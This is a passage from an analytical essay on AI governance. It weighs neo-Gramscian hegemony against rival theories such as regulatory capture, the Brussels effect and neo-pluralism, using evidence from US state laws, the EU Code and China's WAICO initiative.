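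These are rival ideas about access and authority, but the Chinese texts describe much the same dangers and thresholds as the American ones for models that could help someone make a weapon. WAICO also lacks the social base that Gramsci thought a counter-hegemony needed. Its members are governments, several of them hostile to independent movements at home, and they may have joined for different reasons. Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership at the launch, but his praise is little evidence of what Kazakhs want.

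Open-weight models do not fill the gap. Someone who downloads Kimi doesn't have to agree with Moonshot, the Chinese government or other users, and usually just wants a good model at a low price. Amazon and Meta also publish weights, without opposing the American developers' leadership. Like the Action Party in Gramsci's account, the users of open models have no programme of their own, and because they are mostly customers, they have no organisation either. They also depend on companies, and now perhaps on Beijing's licensing officials, for the next model.

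Publishing weights could become part of a counter-hegemony if people organised around it. If several WAICO members, with public support at home, paid for shared open models and agreed their own tests for deciding which were safe to publish, they would have a base, an institution and a different answer to the question that safety frameworks address. WAICO's plans do mention building open-source ecosystems together. But Ramich and colleagues cite a Chinese scholar's view that China can move from following global rules to making them only once its technical standards are more widely used abroad, which suggests that such a counter-hegemony is far off.

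### No hegemony, but not separate spheres

Cox classed the period from 1875 to 1945 as non-hegemonic because rival powers no longer accepted British doctrines as common sense. AI governance now looks similar in some ways. Ramich and colleagues find the rules fragmenting as the United States, the EU and China put more weight on sovereignty. Washington and Beijing each restrict what the other can get, and few large American technology companies appeared at the Shanghai conference where WAICO was launched.

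But the spheres overlap a good deal. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the testing network that Britain and the United States helped set up. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration before they joined WAICO. These governments seem to be taking what each side offers, as one would expect when neither side leads them. China and the United States also set up a dialogue in September, with a channel for notifying each other of incidents involving advanced AI.

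The absence of hegemony therefore fits China's position better than the other two readings, as long as it doesn't imply completely isolated blocs. Chinese experts have largely accepted the American developers' account of which capabilities are dangerous and how to test for them. But their government has not accepted that developers should write the rules and decide on release, and its own assessments and export controls suggest that it holds the opposite view.

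A national AI law could change this assessment. The legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans, but Legal 500 reports that no official draft has appeared. If the law required safety frameworks, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, passive revolution would become the better description, because the Chinese state would have imported the developers' main tool while keeping its power over what they release.

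## Other explanations compared on the same evidence

A Gramscian can explain China's record only by saying that the American developers' hegemony stops at the Chinese border. Other theories explain both the spread of safety frameworks and its limits without hegemony, and five of them are worth comparing on the same evidence.

### Five rival theories

Regulatory capture is the most familiar alternative explanation. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation by offering politicians votes and money, and then shape it for their own benefit. Wei and colleagues' definition adds that the result harms the public. Pressure is enough for capture to work, even if legislators don't believe what the companies tell them.

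The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad because the EU's market is large. A company that wants European customers has to meet European standards, and it applies them everywhere if making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Having paid to comply, it may then ask its own government to impose the same rules on its competitors.

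Peter Haas, a political scientist who studied environmental agreements, emphasised networks of experts he called "epistemic communities", whose members agree on what causes a problem and what counts as good evidence. Governments consult these experts when they face a danger they do not understand, and countries that consult the same network end up with similar rules.

Neo-pluralists start with companies but expect them to disagree. Falkner (2009), in *Business and Global Climate Governance*, takes up the political scientist Charles Lindblom's point that business has a privileged position, because societies depend on investment that governments can encourage but not command. Yet any particular rule costs some companies more than others. Falkner describes three common splits:

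- International companies often want one rule everywhere, while national ones resist it. The chemical industry supported international limits on ozone-depleting substances long before many of the domestic industries that used them.
- Companies that can meet a standard cheaply may welcome it because it burdens their competitors.
- Companies at different points in a supply chain may want different things. European supermarkets stopped selling genetically modified food against the wishes of biotechnology firms.

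All three have parallels in AI. OpenAI wanted several states to pass matching laws, and Anthropic wanted a "level playing field" with developers that had not yet paid for safety work. Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who runs models, opposed a ban on Chinese models.

The last theory, functional convergence, explains the spread of safety norms without leaders or lobbyists. Comparative lawyers such as Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz observed that legal systems facing the same practical problem tend to reach similar solutions, even from different starting points. On this view, regulators chose safety frameworks because few other tools suit a technology that changes every few months and that mainly its developers know how to test.

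Some of these theories can be true together. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011), a set of exercises on testing causal claims within a single case, uses a distinction by the political scientist Sherry Zaks. Accepting one explanation means rejecting another if the two exclude each other, but if they work independently, showing that one operated does not test the other. Capture and functional convergence come close to excluding each other, because a rule that harmed the public is unlikely to have been the best tool available. Hegemony and expert persuasion are compatible, since a Gramscian would ask why these particular experts had the knowledge and the access.

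### What each theory leads one to expect

Stigler, Bradford and the others were not writing about frontier AI, so the entries below are after-the-fact inferences from the mechanisms they describe. "Either" means the theory would also have fitted the opposite result.

| Observation | Hegemony | Capture | Brussels effect | Experts | Neo-pluralism | Functional convergence | Where predictions differ |
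|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company wording in statutes | Expected | Expected | Unexpected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Only on the Brussels effect |
| California and New York drop audits | Either | Expected | Unexpected | Unexpected | Either | Either | Capture against experts |
| Illinois keeps an audit | Either | Unexpected | Expected | Expected | Either | Unexpected | Capture against experts, in reverse |
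| Meta refuses to sign the EU Code | Either | Unexpected | Not covered | Not covered | Expected | Not covered | Capture against neo-pluralism |
| The June 2026 order | Unexpected | Unexpected | Not covered | Unexpected | Expected | Unexpected | Neo-pluralism against most others |
| Wide use of open-weight models without frameworks | Unexpected | Unexpected | Unexpected | Not covered | Expected | Not covered | Neo-pluralism against three others |

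Company wording in the statutes is weaker evidence of the developers' influence than it appears, because five of the six theories would lead us to expect it. It counts only against the Brussels effect. CSIS adds that the EU's negotiators used the compute threshold in President Biden's executive order as a benchmark, so on that point Washington influenced Brussels. Experts also told CSIS that SB 1047 would have seemed too burdensome at the time even to committed European supporters of AI safety. Europe's influence has grown since then, at least on company documents such as Anthropic's compliance framework.

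Functional convergence explains the framework itself well, since it appears in all nine of the texts that CSIS compared, but it poorly explains whom the rules cover. If only a few tools work, one would expect more agreement on where to use them. A Michigan bill, for example, would apply to developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and $100 million across their models in the previous year. CSIS thinks the bill's sponsors were aiming at cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1. New York's legislators removed a similar clause for distilled models.

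Capture explains why California and New York dropped the audit duty but not why Illinois kept it, since much of the technology industry opposed the Illinois bill. Expert persuasion explains Illinois but not California, where the final law did not require outside assessment even though Governor Newsom's own expert group had recommended it. A shortage of auditors, a possible explanation under functional convergence, was no reason to drop the duty altogether, since legislators could delay its start, as Illinois did.

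Neo-pluralism attributes the difference to how united the companies were. OpenAI and several trade associations lobbied against SB 53, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic opposed the Illinois bill. The Brussels effect suggests this was partly because both companies had signed the EU Code, which already required outside evaluation, so a similar duty at home may have been less of a burden. However, the Illinois audit mostly checks a company's compliance rather than its models. Alarm about Mythos may also have mattered more than either company's position.

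The theory of hegemony is consistent with either the removal or the survival of an audit requirement, so it did not predict which would occur. An audit leaves the developer free to train and release its models, so a Gramscian can call the requirement's removal a victory for developers and its survival a harmless concession.

Meta's refusal counts against the simplest version of capture, in which the industry got the Code it wanted. A more careful version, in which other companies shaped the Code at Meta's expense, is close to neo-pluralism. Under neo-pluralism, we would expect some company to refuse, but would have no particular reason to expect it to be Meta.

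The June order best distinguishes the theories. It fits Falkner's expectation that states keep their authority over core functions such as security, even where business is strong. A captured government would not force a leading company to switch off its newest product. The order also does not look like a government following expert advice, since many cybersecurity executives thought the threat was overstated. Nor did governments reach the same answer to a shared problem, because China's draft export controls did not cover remote use of models.

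The use of open-weight models is weaker evidence because many customers were probably choosing on price. It still shows a limit of the Brussels effect, which works because companies need access to European customers. A developer that gives its weights away can reach those customers without selling them anything. The US federal government's response is better evidence about regulatory capture than the customers' choices are. If closed developers controlled the government, they would presumably have wanted it to ban their cheap Chinese competitors. It considered a ban but had not imposed one by mid-October.

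Neo-pluralism has no "unexpected" entries in the table, but this makes it look stronger than it is, because the claim that business is powerful, divided and not in control rules out very little. The theory would fail if large companies regularly united and won everything they asked for, or if their wishes made no difference, and neither is likely in a democracy. Falkner's neo-pluralist account also doesn't explain why divided companies and cautious legislators settled on a document with capability thresholds rather than licences, compulsory insurance or liability for damage. Hegemony and expert persuasion both offer an explanation.

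### Objections to neo-Gramscian theory

The theory's critics disagree about what is wrong with it. McNally (2017), in *The Neo-Gramscians in the Study of International Relations*, lists complaints that it neglects material forces, that it reduces everything to class and economics, and that it misreads Gramsci.

Randall Germain and Michael Kenny made the best-known version of that third complaint in 1998. They argued that Gramsci developed his concepts to analyse national societies. He described the state as political society plus civil society, so anyone who applies his ideas to the world should be able to point to an international state made up of a global political society and a global civil society. No such state exists for AI, where the nearest thing to a world government is a series of summits with voluntary declarations.

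Ives and Short (2012), in *On Gramsci and the international*, reply that the objection misreads Gramsci, who treated political and civil society as kinds of social relations and not as territories with borders. His notebooks compare how two international bodies, the Catholic Church and the Rotary Club, worked in different countries. Germain and Kenny also complained that neo-Gramscians find more coherence in the notebooks than is there. Ives and Short answer that scholars dispute the meaning of most political theory, and that fragmentary texts call for closer reading. For explaining AI laws, whether a concept's users define it clearly and keep to the definition matters more than whether Gramsci would have approved of it.

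A related criticism, which McNally credits Leo Panitch with making first, is more damaging to Cox. Panitch objected to Cox's picture of states as "transmission belts" for policies that international institutions devise. Evidence from AI policy supports Panitch, since India's guidelines had domestic roots and American states passed laws that the federal government opposed. McNally wants neo-Gramscians to pay more attention to national politics and to resistance. For safety frameworks, that would mean studying the California and Illinois legislatures more closely than the Seoul summit.

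Peter Burnham objected in *Neo-Gramscian Hegemony and the International Order* (1991) that the theory overemphasises ideology. He thought it repeated the errors of Weberian pluralism, which treats economics, politics and ideas as separate causes, none of them fundamental. He wanted to start instead from the relation between capital and labour. In *Gramsci’s Marxism and international relations* (2007), Budd makes a similar case about the decades after 1945, which Cox described as a time of American leadership by consent. Budd argues that western Europe followed the United States largely because it needed military protection from the Soviet Union, and because a long boom, which he attributes to rearmament, limited rivalry among the allies.

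Applied to AI, the same argument would be that governments accepted the developers' frameworks because they needed the developers' models. Users' behavior partly supports this, since many moved to cheaper models from developers without frameworks. State legislatures' behavior is harder to explain this way, because they strengthened their laws in 2026 while open-weight models were only months behind the developers' models and the White House was pressing states to stop. Needing access to Claude or ChatGPT gave legislatures no reason to strengthen those laws.

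Neo-Gramscians can also answer that they never left force out. McNally quotes Cox's statement that dominance is necessary for hegemony but not sufficient. Jon Beasley-Murray takes the objection further and argues that in a crisis the ruling class's ideology stops mattering, so scholars should look at habit and domination instead. Sau (2024) replies in *Hegemony and crisis* that consent takes several forms and that crises affect workers' habits too. The form of consent also differs among American states. New York may have matched California's terms mainly for convenience, but Illinois added a duty that much of the industry opposed, which is better evidence that its legislators believed in the norm.

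Some consent may only be apparent. According to Diggit Magazine, James C. Scott, who studied how subordinate groups resist, argued that people may conform in public while keeping their disagreement private. The six companies that signed the Seoul pledge but published no framework may be an example, although cost or neglect would explain the missing frameworks equally well.

Worth (2010), in *Recasting Gramsci in international politics*, argues that international relations scholars have relied too much on Cox and largely ignored civil society and writers such as Stuart Hall, who used Gramsci to study popular culture and politics. This criticism is fair for AI safety norms, because almost all the evidence concerns legislators, executives and experts. It shows very little about whether ordinary people have accepted the idea that developers should write their own safety rules.

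### Can anything count against the theory?

A more serious objection is that a Gramscian can treat anything a company does as proof of the theory. Companies that support a rule can be said to be leading, those that oppose it to be defending their position, and those that give way to be making the concessions that hegemony requires. Falkner comes close to this objection when he calls the claim that business represents a capitalist class interest "little more than a truism", though he accepts that it may be true in some vague sense.

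Neo-Gramscians could reply that their theory has a different purpose. McNally writes that they want to transform the world order, not merely explain it. That aim is legitimate, but it is no reason to prefer their explanation of why SB 53 passed.

Cox gave a better reply by saying when hegemony is weak. Budd quotes Cox's rule that a world order is less hegemonic the more its leaders have to build up and use military force. Cox also classified the seventy years before 1945 as non-hegemonic. For AI, the equivalent of military force is legal compulsion, so more orders and penalties against unwilling companies would show that hegemony was failing. A Gramscian who accepts this rule cannot later cite the same orders as proof of hegemony.

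This reply extends to the rest of the theory when such conditions are stated before the evidence is weighed. Each of the eight predictions about AI safety norms set out earlier has a result that would count against it, and several of these occurred. India changed the subject of the New Delhi summit, India and China wrote their own rules, and the US government used force against the company that had done the most to promote the norms. The theory can therefore be wrong about particular steps, which answers the charge that everything confirms it.

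But this method has limits. The conditions were written before the assessment, though most of the events had happened before anyone could have written conditions about AI safety norms. Someone who knew the record could therefore have chosen easy ones.

A defender can also narrow the claim after each failure. After the June order, for example, the claim shrank to cover only legislators in a few American states and Brussels. That is a reasonable correction if the narrower claim can also fail, but narrowing it every time would bring back the original objection.

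Pass (2018), in *Gramsci meets emergentist materialism*, wants to rebuild the theory on critical realism, a philosophy in which underlying causes can operate without producing their usual effects because other causes interfere. This often happens in politics, but the approach also gives theorists another way, perhaps one Pass didn't intend, to excuse almost any failed prediction. To keep the theory testable, a critical realist would have to name the interfering cause and show independently that it was present.

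A proper test of predictions made in advance needs events that nobody has seen yet. If Congress created a permanent federal power to block releases despite united opposition from the leading developers, and officials then used it, that would count against both capture and hegemony. The first Illinois audits, due in 2028, will be a smaller test.

Passing these tests would not show that hegemony explains the record better than other theories, because another theory may predict the same results.

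### Different explanations for different stages

Expert persuasion and hegemony best explain the early spread, from 2023 to the Seoul pledge. Specialists at METR helped Anthropic write the first framework, and British officials took up the idea within weeks. The record does not show whether officials listened because the experts were right or because the leading developers already followed their advice.

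SB 53, the first American law in this area, needs several explanations. Functional convergence explains why it requires a written framework, but not why it doesn't require developers to stop when safeguards fail. Industry pressure is the simplest explanation for that omission, but calling it capture requires evidence that the public was worse off, which nobody has yet shown. Hegemony would be the better explanation if legislators believed that developers ought to keep the final decision, but the published record does not settle whether they did.

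New York's imitation of California resembles the Brussels effect, with California in the place of the EU. Unusually, though, New York weakened its own bill to match. In the "trading up" that Falkner cites from David Vogel's work, international companies promote higher standards abroad to create a level playing field. California's pull explains why the two laws became alike, but the choice of the weaker one probably owed more to the companies' influence.

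Expert persuasion and neo-pluralism explain what happened in Europe better than capture does. Bengio won a requirement that industry had resisted, and the large developers split over whether to sign. Neo-pluralism also best explains most of 2026, when the leading developers disagreed with much of their industry over Illinois, the federal government overruled one of them, and chip companies defended the open-weight models that compete with closed ones.

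That could change with the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027. If governments accept its approval in place of their own tests because they think its standards are right, rival companies will have united behind a rule they wrote and persuaded states to adopt it. That would be hard to explain with neo-pluralism, and it would be the strongest evidence for hegemony so far.
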